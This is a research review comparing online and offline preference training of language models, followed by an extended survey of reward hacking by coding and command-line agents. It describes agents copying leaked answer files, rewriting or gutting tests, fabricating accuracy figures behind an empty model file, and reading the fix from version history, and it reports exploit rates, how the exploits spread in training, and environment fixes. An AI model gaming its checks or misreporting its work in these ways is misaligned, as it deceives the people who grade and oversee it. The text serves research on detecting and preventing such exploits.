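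On all four datasets, both methods improved and then got worse as the KL divergence grew. At the same KL, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their peak win rate was higher on every dataset. The difference at the peak was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Using the same loss for online and offline training makes the comparison fairer, but two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference may still have moved in different directions.

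### Replaying the online data out of order

Online training may perform better because it uses more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the data from an online run (4,000 batches of 32 proxy-labeled pairs at the default settings) and trained a new policy offline on it. With the batches in their original order, the offline run closely reproduced the online one, as expected, because every update was the same.

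An offline policy trained on the shuffled record did little better than one trained on the original dataset, even though it saw the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy. A small amount of shuffling did not lower performance, but more shuffling lowered it significantly.

The shuffled data have good coverage of the final online policy. A mixture of 4,000 successive policies gives every response at least 1/4,000 of the probability that the final policy does, so the coverage constant for that policy is at most 4,000, far smaller than C_global for a language model. The result doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem that DPO needs global coverage, because most possible responses are still missing from the shuffled data and an offline policy can still drift toward them.

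The order of the pairs could matter because training pushes down the probability of rejected responses. In a shuffled run, the policy trains on pairs from the end of the online run before it is likely to generate anything similar, and on pairs from the beginning after it has stopped being likely to. Many of the rejected responses are then already very unlikely, and lowering their probability further causes the squeezing effect.

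Another of the team's experiments, which used the Best-of-2 loss, fits this explanation. This loss raises the probability of the winning response and does not use the losing one. With it, training on the shuffled data matched online training at the same KL, although training on the original pairs still did worse on two of the three datasets.

Chatbot Arena was the exception. Offline IPO came close to the online result when trained on the shuffled data, and offline Best-of-2 did about as well as online training even on the original pairs. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winning responses may be enough on this dataset.

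Order also mattered less for larger policies. As the policy grew to 3 and then 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank considerably on two of three datasets, while the gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank much more slowly. These models are small by current standards, so how much order matters in today's largest models is an open question.

### Good answers that the policy can't yet write

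To test whether poor responses in the original dataset were holding offline training back, Tang and colleagues had the final online policies write both responses to each prompt and had the gold model, instead of the weaker proxy, label them. The new responses were better than the originals, but offline training on them improved only slightly on the fine-tuned starting model, even after 20,000 steps.

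For example, suppose two strong answers, A and B, each start with a probability of 0.05%, and the labels always favor A. IPO's target margin of 5 nats makes A 148 times as likely as B. Training can reach this margin by dividing B's probability by 148 and leaving almost everything else unchanged. The loss on this pair is then zero, but the policy still writes A only about 0.05% of the time.

When the researchers varied which models generated the two responses in each pair, pairs with at least one response from the starting model consistently worked better than pairs from two later policies. A large difference in quality between the two responses didn't help much by itself. The researchers conclude that the data should be close to what the policy would generate at the start of training, as the first batches in an online run are.

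### Why the two methods should tie

Surprisingly, online training helps even when its labels come from a model trained on the same comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions it shouldn't help. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward. The reward that best fits the comparisons is then the implicit reward of some policy π, and π is DPO's solution because DPO fits the same comparisons with the same formula. RLHF then looks for the optimal policy for that reward, which by the closed-form solution is π again. Information theory also suggests no benefit, since sampling from the policy creates no new human judgments.

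The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the best-fitting policies and that training finds them exactly. Real policies fall far short of this. An optimal policy should rank its own responses correctly by their probabilities relative to the reference, but Tang and colleagues found that none of their policies, online or offline, did so significantly better than chance. The best fit also isn't unique in practice, so online and offline training can have the same set of solutions and still reach different ones.

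Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction on Reddit summaries with Pythia models. The policy and the reward model were the same size, started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same human comparisons. For what they call online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, then trained on pairs made up of the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest. All the summaries came from the policy as it was at the start of this stage, so the method amounts to one round of iterative DPO.

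GPT-4o compared the results with summaries written by people. The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three random seeds:

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | Not reported |
| One round of new samples | 56.1% | 60.8% |
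| Offline DPO, then one round of new samples | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Training on one round of new samples beat one epoch of offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes, with the same number of gradient steps. With 600 test prompts, the standard error of a single run is about two points, so this gap is probably real. The small difference between the last two results for the larger model may be noise.

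Having more samples doesn't explain the gap, since nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online stage added only about half a point. Weaker control of drift in offline training is harder to rule out. Swamy and colleagues argue that it can't be the whole explanation, partly because both methods used the same DPO penalty. But as Nguyen and colleagues argue, this penalty resembles a true KL penalty only when the pairs come from the current policy, so it may restrain drift better on new samples than on old ones.

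In another test, the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote the offline pairs and GPT-4o labelled them. The win rate of offline DPO rose from 49.7% to 56.8%, about the same as the original online result. GPT-4o was also the judge, so some of the improvement could come from labels that better matched the judge's preferences. Still, the result agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that data from the starting model help. A further round of new samples raised the win rate to 65.2%, and using offline data from the starting model can't fully explain that increase.

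### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor a different explanation, which they call the generation-verification gap. For many tasks, recognizing a good answer takes a simpler rule than producing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so a reward model can learn to judge summaries well from a limited dataset. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO must learn the more complicated policy directly from the same comparisons.

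Some of their evidence supports the first part. On held-out comparisons, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had a likelihood of 0.593 and DPO's implicit reward had 0.526, where guessing would give 0.5. In best-of-n sampling, a much smaller reward model worked about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging these summaries is relatively simple.

Tang and colleagues similarly found that the online policies wrote better answers than the offline ones but were worse at judging answers. The online policies classified the original pairs correctly slightly less than half the time, compared with about 60–70% of the time for the offline policies.

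If the explanation is right, the benefit of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the model had to summarize a post in two words, which made writing almost as easy as judging. Training on a round of new samples after offline DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary hidden from the model. To judge perfectly, a reward model would need the hidden summary, and any model that had it could copy it. Training on new samples changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352.

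Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset covers them better and offline training can't drift as far from the data. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that can't learn the hidden summaries may not give useful scores to new samples.

The shuffling test is also hard to explain in this way. The shuffled pairs carried the proxy's labels, so the offline policy learned from the same supposedly simple reward as the online policy, but it still did much worse on most of the datasets. A simple reward may help online training, but the policy also seems to need pairs close to its current outputs.

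Swamy and colleagues also expect the gap to vanish once there is enough human data to determine the policy directly. But the gap stayed roughly constant across the dataset fractions they tested for training.

### PPO and partly online training

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the best-known comparison of PPO with offline DPO, found that PPO performed better. As Swamy and colleagues describe the argument, offline training faces a harder optimization problem with extra local minima. They object that new samples shouldn't make the same loss easier to optimize. Switching from DPO to PPO changes the loss as well as the samples and adds a critic, so such a comparison can't isolate the effect of online sampling. There is also no clear way to run PPO offline, which is one reason Tang and colleagues chose IPO.

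New samples seem to help even when the generating model isn't updated at every step. In Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online experiments, DPO with up to 100 training steps between updates did about as well as fully online DPO and much better than offline DPO. Similarly, light shuffling did no harm in Tang and colleagues' test. If useful responses can spread through training on slightly stale samples, overrated ones can too, so an exploit could also grow without updates at every step.

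### Two opposed claims about reward hacking

Some researchers expect offline training to avoid reward hacking because it never queries a reward model. This is reasonable because Dai and colleagues identify errors on unfamiliar responses as a primary cause of overoptimization, and a reward model can't introduce those errors into training if it never scores the responses. Song and colleagues claim nearly the opposite, that online methods are less prone to reward hacking because they control drift better.

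The first claim is true only of exploits that spread because a live reward model rewards them. Tang and colleagues found one while building their experiment. Their preference model read both responses together and slightly favored one position, which online training easily exploited. They fixed this by having the model judge each pair in both orders. An offline policy can't discover such a flaw by trial and error. But the offline policies also got worse after their peak, so doing without a live reward model didn't prevent overoptimization. Dai and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a reward model can learn the wrong preferences from its data, and DPO trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

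The second claim fits the results better, since online training had higher win rates at the same KL on all four datasets. But this doesn't show that the online policies had fewer exploits. Their win rates also fell after peaking, and a policy can gain more from good responses while producing more exploits.

Suppose that one policy beats the baseline with 60% of its answers across the board. Another writes ordinary answers 80% of the time, which win 70% of their comparisons, and exploits the other 20% of the time, which win 20%. Its overall win rate is

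0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

The two policies get the same result on this measurement, and they could also be equally far from the reference. A large KL from the reference doesn't necessarily mean that a policy is exploiting the reward, either. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, policies trained with BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar tokens, avoided overoptimization at distances where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had already gotten worse.

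Rare exploits are even harder to detect. With 2,048 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.1 percentage points. An exploit that appears in 1% of the answers can lower the win rate by at most one point, which is less than the standard error. If the gold model shares the proxy's error, the exploit may raise the measured win rate.

Swamy and colleagues checked whether their online policies were merely exploiting the judge, GPT-4o. They calculated a separate score, without GPT-4o, from the policy's fit to the human comparisons and its drift from the reference. A round of new samples improved this score too. This result makes it less likely that the higher win rates came only from the judge's weaknesses, but it doesn't show what the policies had learned to write.

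### Counting exploits instead of wins

Zhang and colleagues counted one kind of exploit when they compared formatting after offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO, but the penalty for drift differed between the methods. Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal drift but didn't count exploits. A direct test of the opposed claims requires counting exploits at equal drift, which none of these studies did.

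Such a test could plant three exploits with known properties. The first would be a feature, such as a list, that biased raters slightly favor in the original pairs. The second would be an extreme version of a rewarded feature, such as an answer much longer than any in the data. The third would be an odd phrase that the reward model overrates but that never appears in the data.

Offline, iterative and online training would then start from the same policy, with the same loss, reference policy and β, and repeat each run with several random seeds. A shuffled copy of the online data would provide a useful fourth condition. The three routes to an exploit lead to different predictions:

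| Planted exploit | Offline, original pairs | Online | Offline, shuffled online data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature favored by raters | Spreads | Spreads | Spreads |
| Extreme version of a rewarded feature | Can spread by drift | Spreads if sampled and overrated | Can spread by either route |
| Odd phrase, overrated by the reward model | No particular reason to spread | Spreads if sampled often enough | Can spread if the online run sampled it |

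Iterative training with a frozen reward model should resemble the online column, though an exploit has fewer chances to build on itself between rounds.

Online training can only reinforce the odd phrase if it isn't too rare at the start. An online run like Tang and colleagues' draws 256,000 responses. A phrase with a starting probability of one in a thousand would appear in about 256 of them, even if it never became more common. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploits had been rewarded 234 to 804 times by the time they took hold, so 256 is within that range, although those experiments used GRPO. A phrase with a starting probability of one in a million would probably never appear.

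Researchers should also calculate the probability of each planted exploit directly at every checkpoint. If drift makes an exploit a hundred times as likely but leaves it at one in 10,000, a sample of 2,048 answers will usually not contain it. Researchers could compare the methods both at equal KL and at equal true reward, since a method that improves the answers faster may also reach its exploits sooner.

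Finally, the gold model could relabel the shuffled online data. If the odd phrase spread under the proxy's labels but not under the gold labels, the reward model's error would be the cause. If it spread under both, drift would be the more likely cause.

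## Exploits that only interaction with an environment reveals

Most of the exploits described so far, such as a padded summary or a phrase that fools a judge, fit inside a single response. But language models now often work as agents that run commands, read files and call tools, sometimes for dozens of steps before an automatic test grades the result. Whether their actions amount to an exploit then depends on the environment. A folder may contain a copy of the expected answers, or the grading program may accept a useless file. An agent can find this out only by trying, and training can reinforce an exploit only after some agent has found it.

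### The probability of a sequence of actions

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, describe an environment by the observations an agent can receive, the actions it can take, a transition rule that gives the next observation, and a reward rule. A language model chooses its action a_t at step t on the basis of the history h_t, which is the task plus all earlier actions and observations. The probability of a whole course of action, or trajectory, is therefore a product over the steps:

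P(trajectory) = product over t of π(a_t | h_t) · P(next observation | h_t, a_t).

At each step, training can change the policy's factor, π(a_t | h_t), but not the environment's.

Suppose the developers of a coding task accidentally left a file with the expected answers in the agent's workspace. To exploit it, the agent has to look beyond the files it needs, open this one, use the answers instead of doing the work, and submit them in the right form. In the table, each step's probability assumes that the agent has taken the earlier steps, and the last column assumes 256 attempts per training step.

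| Situation | Looks around | Opens the file | Uses the answers | Submits correctly | Whole exploit | Expected exploits per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 25% | 80% | 0.4% | 1 |
| After honest tasks that reward looking around | 80% | 10% | 25% | 80% | 1.6% | 4 |
| After some exploits have earned reward | 80% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 28.5% | 73 |
| After the developers remove the file | 20% | 0% | – | – | 0% | 0 |

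The second row shows how ordinary training can make an exploit more likely before the exploit has received any reward. Looking around a workspace is usually good practice, so training on ordinary tasks rewards it, and this makes the exploit four times as likely.

The file also gives the agent information that it couldn't get by writing more responses. If the expected answer is a random ten-digit number, the agent has one chance in ten billion of guessing it, but can simply copy it after opening the file.

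### Why a log can't reinforce an action nobody took

When an online method samples a trajectory, it moves the policy's parameters in the direction

advantage · (sum over t of the gradient of log π(a_t | h_t)).

The environment's transition probabilities drop out of the policy gradient because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. Training therefore requires only a trajectory and its reward, not a description of the environment. If the trajectory is a successful exploit, the update makes every step the policy took more likely, including its first inspection of the workspace.

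A fixed log of trajectories in which no agent opened the file could have come from an environment where the file contains the answers and copying them earns full marks, or from one where the file is empty. An offline method trained on this log with the same starting policy and random seed will produce the same policy in either case. Online training will produce different policies once agents start opening the file.

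Through drift, the offline policy may still become more likely to open the file, perhaps because the successful agents in the log looked around more. A learned reward model could score a trajectory that nobody tried, but it would have to guess what the environment would have returned. (If earlier agents did carry out the exploit, the log contains its outcome, and a policy can learn it from there.)

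Coverage also gets worse as trajectories get longer. When two policies act in the same environment, the ratio of their probabilities for a trajectory is the product of their probability ratios for each action, because the environment's transition probabilities cancel. A policy that is twice as likely as the logged agents to take each action in a sequence is 1,024 times as likely to produce a sequence of ten actions, and about a billion times as likely to produce one of thirty. The coverage theorems therefore guarantee even less about agents than about single responses.

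### Finding a version that works

A policy may fail at an exploit several times before it finds a version that earns reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed this when they trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models were allowed to rewrite the tests that graded their code, though no prompt told them to.

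Many sampled programs tampered with the tests from the first training step. Most of these attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that the policy's own program couldn't pass. After about 10 steps, the policy went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, it returned to tampering, this time with tests that checked nothing, and this soon became its dominant behavior. The pattern held for both models across five random seeds.

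A log of the first ten steps would contain a lot of tampering, nearly all of it with a low reward. An offline method that learned from those rewards would probably teach the policy to avoid tampering. The online policy also learned to avoid it at first, but it kept producing new programs, and the environment eventually rewarded one that tampered.

Wu and Tang traced the renewed tampering to a shortage of reward from legitimate solutions. When they switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to tampering, though Llama did. They also limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models resumed tampering. As in the experiments with AI judges, an exploit has a larger advantage when the other attempts at the same problem fail.

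Online training doesn't always find an available exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. Each model submitted both a solution file and a test file, so it could also earn reward by changing the puzzle or the test. Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of the eight models learned to exploit this. Most of the others did so only after fine-tuning on examples that included a few exploits.

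One of those two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, exploited the reward only by changing the puzzle's target to match a result it could reach, and never by changing the test. By the end of training, it did this in about 60% of its answers. This exploit differs little from an honest solution, because the model still writes valid arithmetic and only has to alter the target. That may be why the model learned it through reinforcement learning without help.

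The research group EleutherAI had even less success producing exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable test. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The team tried many variants, including some in which the model got feedback on a first attempt, but the models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent exploits were buggy programs that passed an incomplete test.

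Models in the same family readily learn exploits in other environments. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* presents three environments in which Qwen3-4B does so. One involves overwriting tests, another flattering users in a medical chat, and the third writing biographies. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily transfer test exploitation from one programming problem to another. The variety of exploits probably made this transfer harder, because being rewarded for one of the 26 kinds teaches a model little about how to carry out another.

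Some experiments tell the model about the environment's weaknesses before reinforcement learning begins, either in the prompt or in specially written training documents, so the model doesn't have to find them itself. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) takes this approach, following a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Such experiments can show how strongly training amplifies an exploit that the model knows about, but not how long an uninformed agent would take to find it.

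### Why the initial rate doesn't fix the onset

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest set of training runs on this question. The researchers ran GRPO 325 times on LeetCode problems, using Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and recorded over 19 million sampled programs. In 305 of the runs, the policy could supply its own version of the tests. In the other 20, the grader accepted any program that passed the example tests in the prompt, so memorizing the expected outputs was enough. In each episode, the policy wrote only one program and the environment ran it, so the experiment covers how an environment's reward affects an exploit, but not how an agent assembles one over many steps.

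Deng and colleagues define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled programs exploit the loophole. In the runs with visible examples, programs that used a wrong method but happened to pass the examples were fairly common early on. Programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer at first but eventually dominated, probably because listing the outputs passes every time, while a wrong method passes only on some problems.

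The initial rate of exploitation did not determine the onset. A policy that exploited the loophole more often at the start could take much longer to reach the 50% mark than one that rarely exploited it at first. For the same starting policy, onset also varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of samples per problem, and it differed even between repeated runs with identical settings. Drawing more samples tended to make onset earlier, as we would expect if the policy must first find the exploit by chance. Four orderings that the researchers designed to delay exploitation nearly doubled the average time to onset compared with four simpler orderings of the same problems.

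This seems to conflict with an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a Llama model with one billion parameters wrote stories and earned a hidden reward for using an arbitrary word. The rarer the word was at the start, the longer it took to spread:

| Word | Share of stories before training | Training steps until half the stories used it |
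|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that an exploit's rarity can delay it but not prevent it, though the experiment did not test very rare exploits. The percentages match counts out of 640 stories. If the sample was that size, "Tuesday" had appeared once, and a starting rate of one in 640 is much higher than the one in a million of the earlier example.

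The two sets of results are compatible, because the starting rate can determine the order when the runs differ in little else. Comparisons between different policies and training settings involve other factors, three of which could explain much of what Deng and colleagues found.

An attempted exploit may earn no reward. Deng and colleagues count a program as an exploit if it tampers with the tests, even if the program then fails. The models in Wu and Tang's experiment made many such attempts at the start, but tampering didn't become dominant until the policy produced a version that worked.

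Honest solutions also compete with exploits for the same updates. In a different writing task, Prime Intellect varied how it calculated the visible part of the reward. The hidden word took over after 38 steps when the visible task was almost impossible, but only after 77 when the policy could keep improving at it. This competition may also explain why Deng and colleagues saw exploitation begin early when they put the easiest problems first. That order grouped the hardest problems late in training, when few honest solutions could compete.

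Finally, an exploit can spread between problems. Deng and colleagues built this into a simulator that predicts the onset without running the full training. Let x be the change, since training began, in the log odds that the policy exploits a given problem. Leaving out the learning rate and a smoothing term, each training step updates x to

(1 + a) · x + b,

where a and b depend on what the policy did, and what reward it got, across the current batch. The first term strengthens or weakens a change that has already happened. The second can raise x on a problem outside the batch, where the policy may never have tried the exploit. Since x starts at zero, the first change on any problem has to come through b. After fitting this model to ten runs with the smaller Qwen, the researchers predicted the median onset for eight training setups with the larger one to within 11.3% on average.

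Even the initial rate is hard to measure when an exploit is too rare to appear in ordinary samples. In a separate project, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of a model on exploits and began the original model's answers with the copy's reasoning, which made exploits more common. The team then corrected for how unlikely the original model was to reason that way. Early in training, the estimates were still orders of magnitude below the true rate.

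### Exploits that take many steps

Real agents often combine several weaknesses. In *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), annotators examined 456 runs chosen from more than 31,000 public runs on three agent benchmarks. They found 419 separate exploits in 314 of the 456 runs, or 69%. Because the researchers selected these runs, that percentage is not an estimate of how often agents exploit benchmarks in general.

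In 110 of the exploits, the weakness the agent used first was different from the one that produced the reward. The order was fairly consistent: access to protected information came first 69 times and last only four times, while weaknesses in where the reward came from or in how the grader handled failures came first five times and last 77 times. An agent that never took the early steps could not have reached most of the later ones.

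Agents usually did legitimate work before attempting an exploit. The median attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. The annotators couldn't match 43% of the cases to a known type of enabling condition. In about half of those, the agent had relied on a workspace feature that turned out not to affect grading. These attempts may look much like successful exploits in a transcript, and only the grader's response distinguishes the two.

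A deployed agent can also find an exploit that its training never rewarded, and then repeat it within the same session, because its earlier observations change what it does next. Roth and colleagues had three models play Wordle, a word-guessing game, ten times in a row, with the solution in a hidden file and the earlier games still in memory. The models often played several games before they found and used the file, but after using it once, they almost always did so again. Two other models never used the file in this setup. The evidence is limited to 20 sequences per model.

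### How readily trained agents exploit new tasks

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models, all older than the current frontier, on work with files and a command line. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing datasets, and the agents could complete them honestly. An automatic classifier sorted exploits into six categories:

- using leaked answers or other information outside the task
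- tampering with the evaluation
- skipping or faking required steps
- gaming the output format or a proxy measure
- fitting the work to visible checks
- disrupting the evaluation.

Skipped or faked steps made up 31% of the exploits, and leaked information made up 24%. In a manual check of 50 runs that the classifier had flagged, three were not real exploits.

The benchmark includes two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%). R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, exploited them 13.9% of the time (10.0–18.5%), a difference too large to be due to chance.

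It is less clear that reinforcement learning explains the difference between R1-Zero and V3, because their post-training was entirely different. R1-Zero may have learned to exploit tests, or V3 may have learned from good examples not to. Thaman describes V3's post-training as focused on supervised fine-tuning, but it may have included some reinforcement learning too, in which case the models differ in how much they received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with reinforcement learning, yet they had exploit rates of zero on the standard tasks.

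The samples are also small. The design allows at most about 275 observations per model, or roughly 70 for each of the four kinds of task, so a single exploit would put the rate for that kind at about 1.4%. V3's reported rates for the four kinds range from 0.4% to 0.8%, so they can't be simple proportions. The overall comparison is more reliable.

Neither DeepSeek model trained on these tasks, so the benchmark measures how readily a finished model exploits an unfamiliar environment. Finding out when or how R1-Zero acquired the tendency would require following it through training, as Deng and colleagues did with much smaller models and simpler loopholes.

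All 13 models exploited the tasks more often when Thaman made honest work harder and left the available exploits unchanged. V3's exploit rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%, while the two Claude models went from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones. The extra steps may matter because each one adds a chance of failure. If each honest step succeeds 97% of the time, 12 steps in a row succeed 69% of the time and 23 steps only 50%, while a short exploit's chance of success stays the same. In one recorded case, an agent used leaked answers to finish a task in two tool calls instead of the usual eight or so.

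Exploits also became more common when Thaman linked tasks into chains, rising sharply at a length of five. The fifth task is the first that the grader checks against data or limits hidden from the agent. Before that, an honest agent can largely verify its own work.

### Changing what the environment returns

In the earlier table, removing the answer file reduced the exploit's probability to zero without changing the policy. Thaman tested four such changes to the environment. Before these changes, the average exploit rate across models and tasks was 6.5%. The 13 models averaged 4.6% on the standard tasks, so the 6.5% figure presumably includes harder tasks or longer chains.

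| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomized intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted access to files | 4.1% |
| Stricter, protected grading | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The success rate barely moved, from 83.2% with no changes to 82.8% with all four, so the agents didn't need the exploits to do the work. If each change had removed its share of exploits independently of the others, all four together would have left an exploit rate of about 1.3%. The actual rate was lower, which suggests that the changes stopped partly different exploits. This makes sense for exploits that take several steps, since blocking any necessary step stops the exploit.

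The models' weights were the same in both versions of the environment, so the experiment shows how much a better environment protects against agents that are already trained. It doesn't show whether training in such an environment would have made agents less inclined to exploit an unprotected one.

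## What fixed agent trajectories can still teach

An agent that trains only on recorded runs gets no feedback on actions missing from them, so it can't discover an exploit for itself. But even without any feedback during training, it can copy an exploit that an earlier agent carried out, or learn a habit from one exploit and apply it to another.

### How filtering keeps exploits in the data

Developers often collect runs from a stronger model, keep the ones that pass an automatic test, and fine-tune a smaller model to imitate them. The loss, in the form given by *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), is

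−(average over the recorded steps of log π(y_t | h_t)),

where h_t is again the history before step t, and y_t is the agent's reasoning together with its action. Every step of a kept run becomes something to imitate, including the steps of an exploit.

One of the runs that Thaman recorded would pass such a filter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a prediction model. The agent read the checking script, made up plausible accuracy figures and saved an empty model file, and its submission passed all the automatic checks. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time. Agents gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploits on Thaman's benchmark, and a model fine-tuned on such runs would learn to imitate the rationale too.

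If exploits always pass the test, filtering divides their share of the data by the overall pass rate:

share after filtering = share before filtering / pass rate.

The table shows the effect for 1,000 runs on easier tasks and 1,000 on harder ones, with invented numbers.

| Tasks | Honest passes | Exploits that pass | Failures | Exploits among all runs | Exploits among passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
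| Easier | 700 | 5 | 295 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Harder | 40 | 20 | 940 | 2% | 33% |
| Both | 740 | 25 | 1,235 | 1.25% | 3.3% |

Most of the increase comes from the harder tasks, where few honest runs pass. Some developers deliberately favor such tasks. The training recipe in *SWE-Master* (2026), a coding agent, drops problems on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. This raised the share of software issues the agent resolved from 54.2% to 57.8%, but it also removes the easiest problems, whose honest runs would otherwise make exploits a smaller share of the training data.

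*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* shows the same dilution without any training. Each agent in a chain saw the previous agent's programs that had passed an exploitable test, then wrote its own. Across all tasks, honest programs generally displaced the exploits. On tasks that the model solved honestly at most half the time, exploits persisted in several chains after the agent that introduced them had left, and in one chain they became much more common.

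Whether a model copies an exploit from examples also depends on the model and on what the exploit looks like. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote exploits in 85% of its programs after seeing ten examples from an agent that mostly hid the exploit in a test configuration file. The rate was 19% when the source agent mostly ended the test program early, an exploit that looks less like ordinary code. GPT-5.5 almost never copied either exploit.

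### Exploits in real collections of runs

In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a training set for coding agents and found that the model generating the runs sometimes looked through a project's version history, which contained the fix it was supposed to write. To prevent this exploit, they removed the later history before generating the runs. About 30% of runs then passed, so keeping only the passing runs would have made any remaining exploit about 3.3 times as common.

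Some passing runs still contained exploits. Tao and colleagues removed about 500 of 14,600 passing runs (3.4%) for low quality, including runs that had cheated by editing the tests. The trained model's resolve rate rose only from 40.4% to 41.0%. The resolve rate doesn't measure whether the model also became less likely to edit tests.

Audits of evaluation runs suggest the share can be much higher. Naman Jain of the coding company Cursor reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% with the history sealed and internet access restricted.

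These runs would add far more exploits to a training set than the fall in score suggests. The model looked up the fix on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell only 14 points when it couldn't. Although it could therefore solve most of those tasks honestly, a developer who trained on the successful runs would mostly teach a model to look up answers.

The share varies a lot between models and setups. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.6 displayed the commit containing the fix on 4.67% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. Removing the later commit history lowered its score by about seven points.

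Developers could have another model screen the runs before training. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Terminal Wrench*. They told three strong models to look for ways to pass tests without doing the work, and confirmed exploits on between 13% and 24% of the tasks in each of five public collections. A GPT-5.4 judge that saw the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results caught 82% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate runs. Without the reasoning, it caught 44% of the exploits.

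The first judge would lower the exploit share among the passing runs in the table from 3.3% to about 0.6%, and the second would lower it to about 2%. Many developers would probably accept either figure, but even 1% can matter.

### What 1.2% of the examples can start

Khalifa and colleagues studied what happens in online training after a model has copied exploits from a fixed dataset. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions to the arithmetic puzzles described earlier. Nobody asked it to cheat, but it sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that passed, of which about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were exploits.

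After five epochs of fine-tuning on this data, the student models almost never exploited the test. Some of them then learned to exploit it within 100 steps of online training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to do so through online training alone, ended up exploiting the test in 85% of its sampled answers. When the researchers removed the exploits from the data before fine-tuning and repeated the online training, its exploit rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles.

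The low exploit rate after fine-tuning is therefore misleading. If a model reproduces exploits at the 1.2% rate in its data, an online training step with 256 responses contains about three of them. Fine-tuning on the recorded runs has then already taught the model exploits that online training might otherwise take a long time to find.

The recorded exploits also seem to have determined which exploit became common. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, while the smaller model that learned to exploit the task without examples always changed the puzzle's target. The models differ in size, so the examples may not fully explain why they used different exploits.

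To vary the share of exploits without changing the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples containing 5%, 10% or 20% exploits. Online training then raised Llama-3.2-3B's exploit rate to about 80% with all three sets, but most slowly with the 5% set. In the other two models, the 5% set also led to a lower final rate. Llama-3.2-3B's rate had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the original data, even though that data contained more exploits than the 100 in the 5% set. This suggests that the share of exploits matters more than their number, at least for small models.

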